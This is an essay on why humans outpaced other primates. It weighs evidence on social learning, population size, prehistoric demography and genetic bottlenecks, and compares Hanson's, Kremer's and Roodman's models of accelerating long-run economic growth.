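Chimpanzees beat the children at some physical tasks, including adding quantities and using the stick. The children did clearly better on five of the six social tasks. Herrmann and colleagues argue that humans' main early advantage is an ability to learn from others, which gives them access to what their group knows.

The equal physical scores are striking because a child of that age already has a brain more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's. But the apes were older, with the chimpanzees averaging ten years and the orangutans six, while the children had most of their mental development ahead of them and could still develop a general advantage. The social tasks also favoured the children because the experimenter was always human, so the apes had to read the gestures and intentions of another species.

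Even if Herrmann and colleagues are right, human success still depends on brains, because learning from others is something brains do. Their experiment is evidence that evolution improved some abilities more than others, rather than making human brains better at everything from the start.

### A puzzle that builds on itself

Many animals learn from each other, but *Human cumulative culture* (Dean, Vale and colleagues, 2015) describes human culture as unmatched in complexity and clearly cumulative. To find out why, an earlier experiment gave groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a box with three stages (Dean, Kendal and colleagues, 2012, *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*). Pushing a door aside released a poor reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to a better one, and turning a dial let it slide further still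 to the best. The animals received carrot, apple and then grapes, and the children received increasingly attractive stickers.

| | Time with the box | Reached stage 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged three and four | 2.5 hours | 15 of 35 |
| Chimpanzees | 30 hours | 1 of 33 |
| Capuchins | 53 hours | none |

In a further experiment, the team taught one chimpanzee in each of four other groups to solve all three stages. Watching the trained chimpanzee did not help the rest of its group much.

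The researchers saw 23 cases of one child telling another what to do and 215 cases of a child giving away a sticker, but no teaching or voluntary gifts of food among the animals. All 15 children who reached stage 3 had received instruction or stickers or had mostly copied what they saw. This was true of only one of the eight children who solved nothing.

The pattern suggests that help from others made the difference, but the experiment did not test whether children could have solved the box alone. Dean took part in a follow-up that did, *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, in which some children reached the last stage without help. Teaching and copying may still have made success more likely, but they weren't necessary. Part of the gap between children and chimpanzees on this box may therefore come from individual problem-solving, which seemed less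 important in the original experiment.

Chimpanzees may also be better at shared learning than the box suggested. In Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, the primatologist Victoria Horner said that the data do not show a complete absence of cumulative culture in chimpanzees. In 2024 Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues reported that none of 66 chimpanzees solved a different puzzle in three months. After the researchers trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, 14 others learned the solution. Chimpanzees can therefore copy a skill that they don't discover on their own, at least when people train the first one.

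### Do larger groups know more?

Learning from others is more useful when there are more people to learn from. Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this in 2013 with 366 men who played a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The players first saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net that was worth more. They then made their own arrowheads and nets over many rounds and could copy others in the group. Larger groups lost less of the original know-how, improved on it more often and were more likely to keep both skills.

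That result may depend on the task. In 2019 Nicolas Fay and colleagues asked 543 people to make paper planes after seeing those made by one, two or four earlier participants. The planes flew further over successive generations when people saw one earlier participant's planes, but not when they saw those of two or four. People who saw more planes had better ones to copy, but may have struggled to remember them. Extra people help only if learners can tell whose work is worth copying and can remember it.

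The most discussed real example is Tasmania. Rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia between about 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, and about 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that this population was too small and isolated to keep all its skills. Archaeologists find bone tools and fish remains at older Tasmanian sites but not at those from the last few thousand years. Henrich counted only about two dozen kinds of tool in use when Europeans arrived, far fewer than on the mainland. Tasmanians and mainlanders had the same kind of brain, so if he is right, a group can lose technology without any change in individual ability.

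Henrich's explanation uses a simple model. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better by luck or insight, and the larger the population, the better the best copy is likely to be. The average change in skill per generation is

change in skill = −α + β·(0.577 + ln N)

Skill improves only if the number of learners, N, is larger than e^(α/β − 0.577), where α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original and β is how much copies vary. This threshold is about 83 people when α is five times β, 616 when it is seven times β, and 4,550 when it is nine times β. A fall in population can therefore wipe out difficult skills, for which α is large relative to β, while leaving easy ones untouched.

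The model also has diminishing returns to population. Doubling the population, N, always adds 0.69β to the change per generation, so going from 1,000 people to 2,000 helps as much as going from 1 million to 2 million.

Krist Vaesen and colleagues disputed this explanation in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They pointed out that the link between population size and skill depends on learners finding and copying the most skilled person in the population. If people learn mainly from their parents or copy whatever is most common, the link weakens or disappears. They also argued that the explanation's predictions conflict with archaeological evidence and with studies of recent hunter-gatherers, whose toolkits often vary more with their environment than with their population size.

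Henrich and colleagues replied that the number of people in a named group is the wrong measure, since people also learn from neighbouring groups. A 2010 study by Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd gives them some support. Among ten societies in Oceania, those with larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complicated ones. But ten societies is a small sample, and other differences between the islands could contribute to the pattern.

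Tasmania is weak evidence because it is a single case with other possible explanations. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that its toolkit suited the conditions there. People may have stopped fishing because other food gave them more for their effort. The losses also came thousands of years after the island was cut off, which fits slow decay but leaves time for many other causes. Population size and contact probably affect how much knowledge a society keeps, as Scerri and Will argue for early Africa, but nobody has shown that population size alone determines it.

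### Was the gain a one-time event?

If shared knowledge explains most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees, the gain from bigger brains may be impossible to repeat. Yudkowsky sets out a series of objections and replies on this question, starting with the objection that humans are more numerous and communicate better than chimpanzees, so the Moon landing exaggerates the power of a single human brain. One reply is that the benefits of communication depend on intelligence, since chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra even if they could transfer skills directly from brain to brain.

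The sceptic can accept that and still argue that speech and writing changed how thinking accumulates across people and centuries. If the ability to accumulate knowledge is a threshold, a species crosses it only once, and even larger brains would not bring the same gain again. Vinding's "zero-to-one difference" is a version of this view.

Yudkowsky's main reply is that humans may have barely crossed the threshold, and could be 1 per cent of the way past it rather than 99 per cent. People spend many years learning what others already know. A population that could copy a complete skill from one mind to another, or make thousands of copies of Einstein, would share knowledge far better than we do.

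The sceptic can reply that the first 1 per cent of the ability to share knowledge may be worth more than all the rest. A thousand people who share knowledge badly might outdo a hundred million who don't share it, yet a thousand who share it perfectly might not outdo a hundred million who share it badly. Yudkowsky objects that if the first step brought most of the gain, it is hard to explain why the printing press seems to have added so much to what speech and writing had already achieved.

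Which side is right depends on how knowledge accumulates. Suppose each generation discovers one unit of knowledge and passes on a fixed share of all it knows. Its knowledge eventually levels off:

| Share passed on | Level reached |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 1% | 1.01 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |

In this simple case, the first 1 per cent adds almost nothing, and most of the gain comes near the end. The sceptic needs a different kind of process, such as the one in Muthukrishna and colleagues' simulations, where knowledge grows little until copying becomes accurate enough, and then grows quickly.

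Yudkowsky also considers a threshold in what a mind can think about. Humans can grasp ideas that chimpanzees apparently can't represent, such as the number 37. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, any mind that reaches the human level can think about anything thinkable, so there is nothing further to gain. A similar idea in computing is that any computer able to imitate a universal machine can calculate whatever any other computer can, given enough time and memory.

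Yudkowsky finds this argument weaker than the one about communication, because being able to carry out any calculation in principle is very different from being able to think well about a subject. Many people never understand linear algebra, and they still wouldn't understand it if they had endless time and paper and used them to simulate von Neumann's brain by hand.

The sceptic argues that large populations, shared knowledge and a threshold of abstraction explain nearly all of human success, leaving little for larger brains themselves to explain. Yudkowsky accepts that hominins crossed important thresholds but doubts that a species as young as ours has already crossed all of them. He also concedes that records of growth can hardly confirm or refute a claim about one-time gains.

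Both sides claim more than the evidence supports. The stone tools Paige and Perreault counted suggest that people were accumulating knowledge by about 600,000 years ago, yet most technology came much later. This counts against the view that crossing a single threshold produced most of the gain. But Yudkowsky's percentages aren't based on any measurement, and room for improvement does not show that improvement would be easy or that each step would make the next one easier.

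Comparing apes with people on science and mathematics may also exaggerate the effect of brain growth. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* notes that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for the activities humans excel at. Chimpanzees may be bad at algebra partly because evolution never selected for anything like it. If so, some of the gap comes from a change in what brains were good for, which a further increase in brain size would not repeat.

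The model by Enquist and colleagues suggests which gains can repeat and which can't. Once knowledge is growing exponentially, its growth rate is the rate at which existing ideas prompt new ones minus the rate at which people forget them. Better memory, writing and teaching can speed up growth by reducing forgetting, but only until nothing is forgotten. After that, growth can speed up only if each existing idea leads to more new ones. More people, better tools or more capable brains might achieve that.

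## How fast did the human niche grow while brains were growing?

Better brains and shared knowledge should both have increased the number of people the land could feed. By Hanson's figures, that number grew about 400-fold between 2 million years ago and the start of farming, at a nearly constant percentage rate, while brains roughly doubled in size. The calculation uses only three population estimates, and modest changes to them would make the growth rate rise or fall over time.

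### Why population can measure the niche

People can multiply much faster than they did over most of prehistory. If each generation is 20 per cent larger than the last, a population doubles in about a century. At Hanson's rate, a population of 10,000 would gain about three people in that time. Something must have limited growth nearly all the time, and the simplest explanation is a limited food supply. When people live near subsistence, an improvement such as a better spear soon increases the population instead of leaving people better fed, so population size roughly reflects how much they can get from their surroundings.

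Hanson notes that this measure stopped working well in the last century or so, when wealth began to grow faster than population. It also has problems in prehistory. William Leonard and Marcia Robertson estimated in 1996 that the larger bodies of early *Homo* raised energy use by 40 to 45 per cent compared with australopithecines. The same food would then support about 30 per cent fewer individuals, so counting heads would miss some of what hominins had gained. Disease and fighting can also keep numbers below what the food supply allows, and people who learn to live in a desert widen their niche without adding much to the population.

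The growth rate also depends on whose population we count. Hanson points out in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (an essay circulated on a mailing list by Finney, 2004) that some groups may have killed off others and taken over their part of the niche. If so, our own ancestors could have multiplied faster than hominins as a whole.

### Three estimates and a growth rate

The same essay attributes the human niche's growth to larger brains and their innovations. It describes this growth as apparently exponential, doubling about every 225,000 years, but notes that "data is scarce".

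Hanson took the two earliest estimates from a review that John Hawks and colleagues published in 2000. They are about 10,000 people 2 million years ago, and about half a million at some time between 1 million and 500,000 BC. The third estimate, about 4 million people in 10,000 BC, comes from a historical atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Hanson dated the middle estimate to 750,000 BC, which gives this sum:

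- From 2 million to 750,000 BC, the population grew by a factor of 50. That is 5.6 doublings in 1.25 million years, or one every 220,000 years.
- From 750,000 to 10,000 BC, it grew by a factor of 8. That is three doublings in 740,000 years, or one every 250,000 years.

On these figures, growth did not accelerate. But 750,000 BC is the middle of a 500,000-year window, and other dates in the window give different answers, as do other population estimates. Henry Harpending and colleagues suggested in 1993 that as few as 125,000 people may have been alive in that period, and Hawks and colleagues mention 6 million for the early years of farming.

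The last column of the table gives the exponent b that makes the growth equation fit all three points. Growth is faster than exponential when b is above 1.

| Estimates used | Doubling time before the middle estimate (years) | Doubling time after it (years) | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's | 220,000 | 250,000 | 0.96 |
| Half a million people in 1 million BC | 180,000 | 330,000 | 0.79 |
| Half a million people in 500,000 BC | 270,000 | 160,000 | 1.16 |
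| 125,000 people in 750,000 BC | 340,000 | 150,000 | 1.29 |
| 6 million people in 10,000 BC | 220,000 | 210,000 | 1.02 |

There is little reason to prefer the first row to the others. The half million figure originated with Kenneth Weiss, who in 1984 combined the area people inhabited with the population density of recent hunter-gatherers, about 0.28 people per square kilometre. Such an estimate rises only when the inhabited area grows. It can't show whether later hominins got more food from each square kilometre, which is one of the main things we would expect cleverer hominins to do.

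Weiss also estimated about 1.3 million people for the Middle Palaeolithic, a figure Hanson did not use. If it applies to about 150,000 BC, the population doubled every 440,000 years from 750,000 BC until then and every 86,000 years afterwards. If it applies to 300,000 BC instead, the later growth was still almost twice as fast as the earlier growth. Weiss's own series therefore suggests acceleration, although its margins of error are large. Some other traditional estimates of prehistoric population assumed exponential growth from the outset, so they can't be used as evidence of exponential growth.

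The starting population figure is no more certain. Hawks and colleagues wrote that they could not directly estimate the size of the species at its origin with any certainty. They inferred a small founding population mainly from anatomy. In the fossils they compared, average cranial capacity jumped from about 475 cubic centimetres in *Australopithecus africanus* to 860 in the earliest members of our lineage, and much of the skeleton changed at the same time. They thought such a sudden change was most likely in a small, isolated group. Hawks has since said in *What do we know about the ancestry of Homo erectus?* that the fossil evidence has grown a lot.

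Genetic evidence has also made that small beginning less certain. Hawks and colleagues said that genetic variation clearly older than 2 million years would count against a population bottleneck at that date, provided selection had not preserved it. *Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage* uses a sample in which 19 per cent of the genetic regions have a common ancestor older than that. Its model assumes that the population fell from 100,000 breeding individuals to 10,000, and it estimates only the date of the fall, about 980,000 years ago, from the data. Still, a population that starts large and then shrinks has a very different history from one that starts at 10,000 and grows.

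Hanson's source also makes a weaker claim than his curve might suggest. The University of Michigan's *Study puts ‘Eve theory’ of human evolution to rest* says the genetic data "do not disprove" simple exponential growth. Hawks and colleagues themselves considered that model too simple to describe the population's history in detail.

### Why genes are a poor census

Geneticists estimate effective population size, which is the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would lose genetic variation by chance at the same rate as the real one. It is usually much smaller than the number of people alive, because children don't count until they breed, some adults leave far more descendants than others, and local groups die out.

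Periods of low population have a particularly strong effect on long-term effective size because it depends on the harmonic mean, an average that gives most weight to small values. A population that spends half its time at 1,000 and half at 100,000 has a harmonic mean of only about 2,000.

Hawks and colleagues used this to reconcile a growing population with the genetic data. Steady growth from about 10,000 people to 6 million gives an ordinary average of more than 900,000, but a harmonic mean of about 64,000. They assumed a third of the people were breeders, which gives an effective size of 21,000. That is close to the 17,500 that Harpending and colleagues estimated from human genomes in 1998. But a population that stayed at 64,000 for 2 million years would also have an effective size of 21,000, so we can't use this number to distinguish 600-fold growth from no growth.

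Harpending and colleagues interpreted the low number more literally, suggesting that our ancestors lived for a million years or more in an area of Africa the size of Swaziland. If so, other hominins with no living descendants made most of the tools archaeologists have found from that period. We could then infer almost nothing from the size of our ancestral population about how many hominins the Old World could feed.

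More recent methods try to track changes in effective size over time. One of them estimates how long ago each stretch of DNA had a common ancestor from the differences between a person's two copies of the genome. *Khoisan hunter-gatherers have been the largest population* applied this method to 14 genomes from Africa, Europe and Asia. Effective size fell between 2 million and 500,000 years ago, and recovered by 200,000 years ago. Hanson's curve rises about 100-fold over the period when effective size was falling.

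The mismatch does not prove that the number of people fell. When a population splits into groups that rarely mix, DNA from different groups has an older common ancestor, which makes the population look larger than it was. Splits and mergers can therefore look like changes in population size. *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure*, by Trevor Cousins and colleagues, proposes such a history. According to a summary by the genetics company VarSome, modern humans descend from two populations that separated about 1.5 million years ago and mixed again about 300,000 years ago, with one contributing roughly 80 per cent of our ancestry.

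### Did our ancestors nearly die out?

The greatest challenge to the idea of steady growth is a claim that our ancestors nearly died out in the middle of the period. Hu and colleagues, in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck* (2023), analysed the genomes of 3,154 living people and inferred that the ancestral population had only about 1,280 breeding individuals from about 930,000 to 813,000 years ago. Popular Science's *An ‘ancestral bottleneck’ took out nearly 99 percent of the human population* reports their estimate that 98.7 per cent of the population was lost at the start of this bottleneck, which implies about 98,000 breeding individuals beforehand.

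With three people for every breeder, the population would have fallen from about 300,000 to fewer than 4,000. Hanson's curve puts the population at between 300,000 and 400,000 at that time. To reach 4 million by 10,000 BC, the survivors' descendants would have had to double about every 80,000 years, nearly three times as fast as Hanson's average. Much of that growth would have been recovery from the crash.

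FitCoal, the method behind this result, infers population history from how many genetic variants occur once in the sample, how many occur twice, and so on. Very different histories can produce nearly the same counts. In *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024) constructed a history with a mild population decline whose expected counts closely resembled those of the severe crash. Given data simulated under this history, two other methods roughly recovered it, but FitCoal inferred a sudden crash instead.

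They also found it odd that Hu and colleagues had detected the crash in African populations but not in others. Africans and non-Africans separated less than 100,000 years ago, so they should share almost all their earlier population history. In *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans* (2025), Cousins and Durvasula found that a model with the crash fitted the data worse than one without it.

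In reply, the original team's *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested FitCoal against ten billion simulations, along with mushi, the program Deng and colleagues had used to find their alternative history. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026) reports that FitCoal matched the benchmark in 194 of 215 categories, while mushi made far larger errors. Only FitCoal detected a population crash in data simulated with one. The team now finds no significant difference between African and non-African populations.

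If mushi's errors affected the alternative history, they could weaken the test by Deng and colleagues. But their main objection was that FitCoal could report a crash that never happened, and showing that it finds a crash when there was one does not answer that. IFLScience also reports that other established methods do not detect the crash. For now, the evidence is too weak to justify changing the population curve to include it.

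Even if the number of our ancestors did crash, the human niche may not have shrunk. Nicholas Ashton of the British Museum objected that a global collapse does not fit the archaeological and fossil evidence. Hu and colleagues replied that hominins then living in Eurasia may not have contributed to modern human ancestry. If so, many hominins could have been alive while our own ancestors were few.

Zhou and colleagues connect the crash with a later rise in brain size. Gingerich's last phase of brain growth begins at about the right time, but its start date is so uncertain that the match is at most weak evidence of a connection. If the connection is real, this growth began after a period of very low population, when the knowledge-sharing loop in Muthukrishna and colleagues' simulation should have been weakest.

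There may have been other, more recent crashes. Hawks and colleagues concluded that the human population never became small again after the species' origin, but Ambrose (2003) noted that virtually all genetic studies of past population size had found a bottleneck late in the ice age. Hanson's curve used the work of Hawks's team, which was the one significant exception.

### Where people could live

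Archaeological sites show more directly how the niche grew, at least in area. Published dates for the first hominin sites in Georgia, China and Indonesia fall between about 1.9 and 1.6 million years ago. Even if the oldest dates are wrong, hominins had settled widely across Asia by 1.4 to 1.2 million years ago. The earliest skulls in Lee and Wolpoff's list date from about the time of this spread and average half the size of the latest ones, so hominins did not need a modern-sized brain to first spread beyond Africa.

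*Homo sapiens* left Africa several times, probably including during a wet period about 125,000 years ago, but the early migrants left no detectable ancestry in people outside Africa today. The lasting expansion began around 50,000 years ago. To find out what had changed, Hallett, Leonardi and colleagues studied 479 dated archaeological layers from Africa, spanning 120,000 to 14,000 years ago (*Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal*, 2025). They matched each layer to a reconstruction of its climate and vegetation. They then tested whether people always preferred the same conditions, moving only when the climate changed, by comparing a model that assumed this with one that let their preferences change.

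To correct for the better survival of recent sites, the team thinned out the later ones until each period had a similar number. They also drew each layer's date at random from its possible range and repeated the process 100 times. The model with changing preferences clearly performed best in 91 of the 100 runs. It showed people making more use of forests and deserts from about 70,000 years ago, with a second expansion from about 29,000 years ago. A different climate reconstruction gave similar results.

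These people already had brains of roughly modern size, so continued brain growth is an unlikely cause. Hallett and colleagues also see no sign of a sudden gain in mental ability or of one widespread new technology. Andrea Manica, who took part in the study, told The New York Times (2025) that people had become "a more connected species", with more ideas moving between groups. Popular Archaeology's *Before dispersing out of Africa, humans learned to thrive in diverse habitats* describes a possible feedback loop in which contact and cultural exchange helped people use more habitats. The sites show the wider range of habitats, but the loop is still a hypothesis.

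A wider niche did not necessarily hold more people. Hallett and colleagues warn that deserts probably supported only small or unstable populations. Their method also can't measure population growth, because they deliberately evened out the number of sites over time.

Food remains are better evidence that people were becoming more crowded. Richard Klein found that tortoises and shellfish at southern African sites became smaller from about 50,000 years ago, as they would if more people were collecting them before they were fully grown. Around the Mediterranean, Mary Stiner and colleagues found that people turned to small, fast animals in several bursts, some of them well before 20,000 years ago. These animals are harder to catch, so people probably turned to them when easier food ran short.

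Hanson's curve allows for little of this late growth. At one doubling every 250,000 years, the population would have increased by less than a fifth between 70,000 years ago and the start of farming. During that time people settled Australia and the Americas, where no hominin had lived before, and moved into new habitats in Africa. Other hominins had already occupied much of Eurasia, so people who replaced them there did not necessarily increase the total. Even so, settling the new continents should probably have added more than a fifth, unless numbers fell elsewhere.

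Human numbers sometimes fell. Hunter-gatherers largely abandoned western and central Europe several times during the later ice ages. *Palaeodemographic modelling supports a population bottleneck during the Pleistocene-Holocene transition in Iberia* (Fernández-López de Pablo, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues, 2019) uses radiocarbon dates to trace a boom as the climate warmed, followed by a bottleneck. *Pan-African model explains Homo sapiens genetic and morphological evolution* reconstructs the last 200,000 years in Africa and finds that changes in climate repeatedly altered both the size of populations and the contact between them. A growth rate averaged over hundreds of thousands of years doesn't show these changes, and depends heavily on whether the chosen dates fall in good times or bad ones.

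### What steady growth would mean

Even if Hanson's rate is right, his explanation for a constant rate, in Overcoming Bias' *The Growth Groove Game*, is that two effects balance. Societies use up the easy ideas, but more capable societies can search more widely.

That balance would imply strongly diminishing returns to inventive effort, though Hanson does not draw this conclusion. If everyone has the same chance of making a useful invention, and each invention raises the food supply by the same percentage, then 400 times as many people should make the food supply grow 400 times as fast. For the growth rate to stay constant, each person's contribution to percentage growth must have fallen by a factor of 400. If larger brains also made people more inventive, the obstacles must have increased even more. Poor communication between scattered groups could account for part of this, because an invention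 in China did little for people in southern Africa.

Another possibility is that brain size determined the niche's size rather than its growth rate. Brains grew by about 38 per cent per million years and Hanson's population by about 300 per cent, both as continuous rates, so each 1 per cent increase in brain size went with about 8 per cent more people. If larger brains caused all of the population growth, going from 700 to 800 cubic centimetres would have nearly tripled the population, and going from 1,300 to 1,400 would have raised it by about 80 per cent. The percentage gain would shrink, but the number of people added would grow, from about 19,000 to more than a million if the population started at 10,000.

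We can't tell from the population curve which of these two accounts is right, or whether brains caused the growth. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson guesses that the key to sustained growth was a set of new mental features that made it easier to pass on innovations through culture. Big enough brains were probably necessary, but further increases in size need not have driven the growth. *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* explains steady growth in a similar way, with a feedback loop between population and technology that settles into a stable growth path.

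The estimates do loosely limit how fast growth could have accelerated. With b = 2, a population that grew from 10,000 to 4 million would have had only about 27,000 members in 750,000 BC, less than a quarter of the low archaeological estimate of 125,000. But the harmonic mean of such a population would be about 20,000, which gives an effective size of nearly 7,000, not far from the roughly 10,000 that many genetic studies find. The case against such rapid acceleration therefore rests on archaeologists' estimates of how many hominins lived across the Old World, and on the assumption that most of them belonged to the population whose growth we are trying to measure.

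## Why did growth speed up after brains had stopped growing?

Brains had stopped growing by the time farming began, but most of the acceleration in population growth came later. The doubling times below come from population estimates for the last million years, which Kremer (1993) compiled in *Population Growth and Technological Change*.

| Period | Population, from start to end | Average doubling time (years) |
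|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 to 300,000 BC | 125,000 to 1 million | 230,000 |
| 300,000 to 10,000 BC | 1 million to 4 million | 145,000 |
| 10,000 to 5000 BC | 4 million to 5 million | 16,000 |
| 5000 BC to AD 1 | 5 million to 170 million | 980 |
| AD 1 to 1500 | 170 million to 425 million | 1,130 |
| 1500 to 1800 | 425 million to 900 million | 280 |
| 1800 to 1900 | 900 million to 1.6 billion | 120 |
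| 1900 to 1960 | 1.6 billion to 3 billion | 67 |
| 1960 to 1990 | 3 billion to 5.3 billion | 37 |

Brains grew only during the first two periods. The early figures are rough, but the overall speed-up is not in doubt. If the population had always doubled every 1,000 years, it would have taken only 21,000 years to grow from a single couple to the 4 million people alive when farming began.

Larger brains may have been necessary for farming and industry, since no small-brained hominin ever farmed, but they can't have triggered either change. People had brains of roughly modern size for at least 100,000 years before farming, and *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* describes technological progress as extremely slow for almost all of the 200,000 years that anatomically modern humans have existed. The trigger may have been a change in climate. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger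 argued in 2001 that the ice age was too dry and its weather too variable for farming. It may also have been growth in the stock of knowledge and the number of people adding to it, since the total amount of human thinking can grow enormously while each brain stays the same size.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson describes history as a few long eras, or modes, each with its own constant growth rate. He measures growth by world product, the value of everything people produce. His figures come mainly from DeLong (1998), but he chose the population estimates for years before 10,000 BC himself.

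| What grows | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Doublings it added | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | about 16 | |
| Hunting economy | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 | 150 times |
| Farming economy | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 | 250 times |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | more than 9.2 | 140 times |

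These numbers come from the May 2000 revision. The abstract of a later version keeps the three economic modes and describes each as growing about a hundred times faster than the last.

Hanson combines an old mode of size x with a new one of size y like this:

world product = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, the two economies add together. The overall growth rate is an average of the two modes' rates, weighted by x^a and y^a, so a determines how early the new mode noticeably affects total growth. If the new mode is a tenth the size of the old one, its growth rate gets 9 per cent of the weight when a is 1, 0.4 per cent when a is 2.4 (the value Hanson found for farming), and 45 per cent when a is 0.094 (the value for industry).

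The change from hunting to farming was sharp, while the change from farming to industry was gradual. Hanson attributes the difference to farmers and hunters competing for the same land and labour, whereas farming and industry helped each other. Better farming freed workers for factories, and factories made better farm tools.

The first row of the table measures brain size rather than economic output, so it does not belong with the others, as Hanson acknowledges. It also describes the largest brain of any animal alive at the time, not the brains of our ancestors. Hanson calculated it from estimates that the mass of the largest animal doubled every 70 million years and its relative brain size every 50 million. He included it because a human economy could not begin until there was a land animal with hands and a large enough brain.

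Hominin brains grew much faster than that, doubling about every 1.8 million years. With them in the first row, the hunting economy would have grown 8 times as fast as the mode before it, instead of 150 times. Even that ratio compares growth in brain size with growth in output, so it has no clear meaning. Only the jumps to farming and industry compare one rate of output growth with another.

The last row has a different problem, because the world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years. Hanson's *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* puts the observed doubling time at about 15 years. The fitted curve only approaches 6.3 years as the change to industry finishes. With these values, output should have doubled in about 13 years in the early twenty-first century, but Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) reports that it took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019. DeLong's series includes extra growth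 for better and more varied goods, which could explain some of the gap.

Hanson also checked the model by fitting it to data up to 1900 and predicting growth over the next century. It predicted 22-fold growth, but actual growth was 37-fold. A plain sum of exponentials came closer, at 35-fold. But the sum needs an extra mode with a doubling time of 58 years, which Hanson finds hard to interpret, and it gives industry a doubling time of 15 years. The number of modes and their speeds therefore depend partly on the formula used to join them.

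The formula also can't explain how a new mode starts. If the farming economy in Hanson's equation is traced backwards, it shrinks to less than one person by about 25,000 BC. Hanson suggests that each mode becomes possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. If so, growth could speed up long after brains stopped changing, because population and knowledge had grown enough to make a new mode possible.

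In *Testing My Growth Model*, a later blog post, Hanson argues that growth should have sped up smoothly from about 100,000 years ago, without a sudden leap 50,000 years ago. To support this, he cites the African evidence against a late revolution in behaviour. But with the values in the table, farming does not double the hunting growth rate until about 8000 BC, so a speed-up that began 100,000 years ago would be evidence against the fitted model.

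### More people, more ideas

Kremer explains the same history with a single process. Inventing something takes the same effort whether ten people use it or ten million. If each person has the same chance of having a good idea, twice as many people produce twice as many ideas, and everyone can use all of them.

The model starts with total output:

output = A·p^α

Here A is the level of technology, p is the population, and α is less than 1 because land is limited, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. Population grows until output per person falls to a fixed level, m, at which births only just replace deaths. That gives

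p = (A/m)^(1/(1−α))

If α is two-thirds, as Kremer suggests, technology that is 10 per cent better supports 33 per cent more people. The next step is to make the growth rate of technology proportional to population:

growth rate of A = g·p

where g is the inventiveness of each person. Combining the two gives

growth rate of p = g·p/(1−α)

The population's percentage growth rate is therefore proportional to its size, which corresponds to b = 2 in the general growth equation dx/dt = c·x^b. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, even though individuals become no more intelligent.

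In Kremer's data, population growth was about half a percentage point per year faster for each additional billion people. Population size explained 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates, or 62 per cent when longer periods counted for more. In one version of the analysis, growth before 200 BC was faster than the model predicts. Kremer suggests that biological evolution and people settling new land might explain this, but it could also be chance.

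Total growth can accelerate even when the returns to each person's inventive effort diminish. Kremer considers a version in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. A population of constant size then makes slower and slower percentage progress, but b is still about 1.7 because the actual population grows fast enough to make up for it. When he chose values to match modern growth as well, a doubling of technology cut a fixed population's percentage rate of progress by about a third.

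Kremer also compared regions that rising seas cut off from each other after the ice age. The regions differed greatly in size, but their people had the same kind of brain. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster.

| Region | Land area (million square kilometres) | People per square kilometre in about 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
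| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

Kremer judged that the four regions' technology ranked in the same order as their land area, which had a 1 in 24 chance of happening by luck. This is some of the best evidence that larger populations invent more, because brain size can't explain the differences. But there are only four regions, and they differed in other ways. For example, the Old World had more animals suitable for farming. Kremer's model also fits poorly in detail. When he adjusted it to give the right population density for the Old World, it predicted only about a sixth of the estimated density for the Americas.

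Population may not be the whole explanation either. In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, Jones (1999) used a similar feedback loop between people and ideas but credited part of the speed-up to better rewards for inventors.

### Adding chance to the curve

Real growth is much less smooth than Kremer's equation. Plagues and wars set it back, and a lucky invention can speed up everything that follows. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, built these accidents into the model. In simplified form, his equation is

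growth rate = s·y^B + δ + random shock

Here y is world output, s reflects how much of it people reinvest, and δ is usually negative, to allow for losses such as tools wearing out. Growth accelerates if B is above zero. The exponent b in the general equation is B plus 1.

Roodman fitted the equation to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and estimated B at 0.55, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by nearly half. He then used the fitted equation to simulate thousands of alternative histories. Actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these simulations. When he ran simulations forward from 2019, the median year in which output became infinite was 2047.

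Roodman uses a simple example to explain the acceleration. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology, and produces one unit of output. If the first three double, output doubles, and if technology doubles too, output quadruples. The economy now has four times as much to reinvest, so each input can grow by four units instead of one, from two units to six. Output then rises ninefold, to 36. In standard growth models, technology improves at a fixed rate regardless of the economy's size, so growth is steady.

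The smooth curve does not fit all the data. In Roodman's simulations using only data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at about the 95th percentile. In similar tests for 1870 and 1913, output was above the 90th percentile. The Industrial Revolution therefore looks like more than ordinary random variation around the curve. Growth since 1990 has also been slower than the model predicts.

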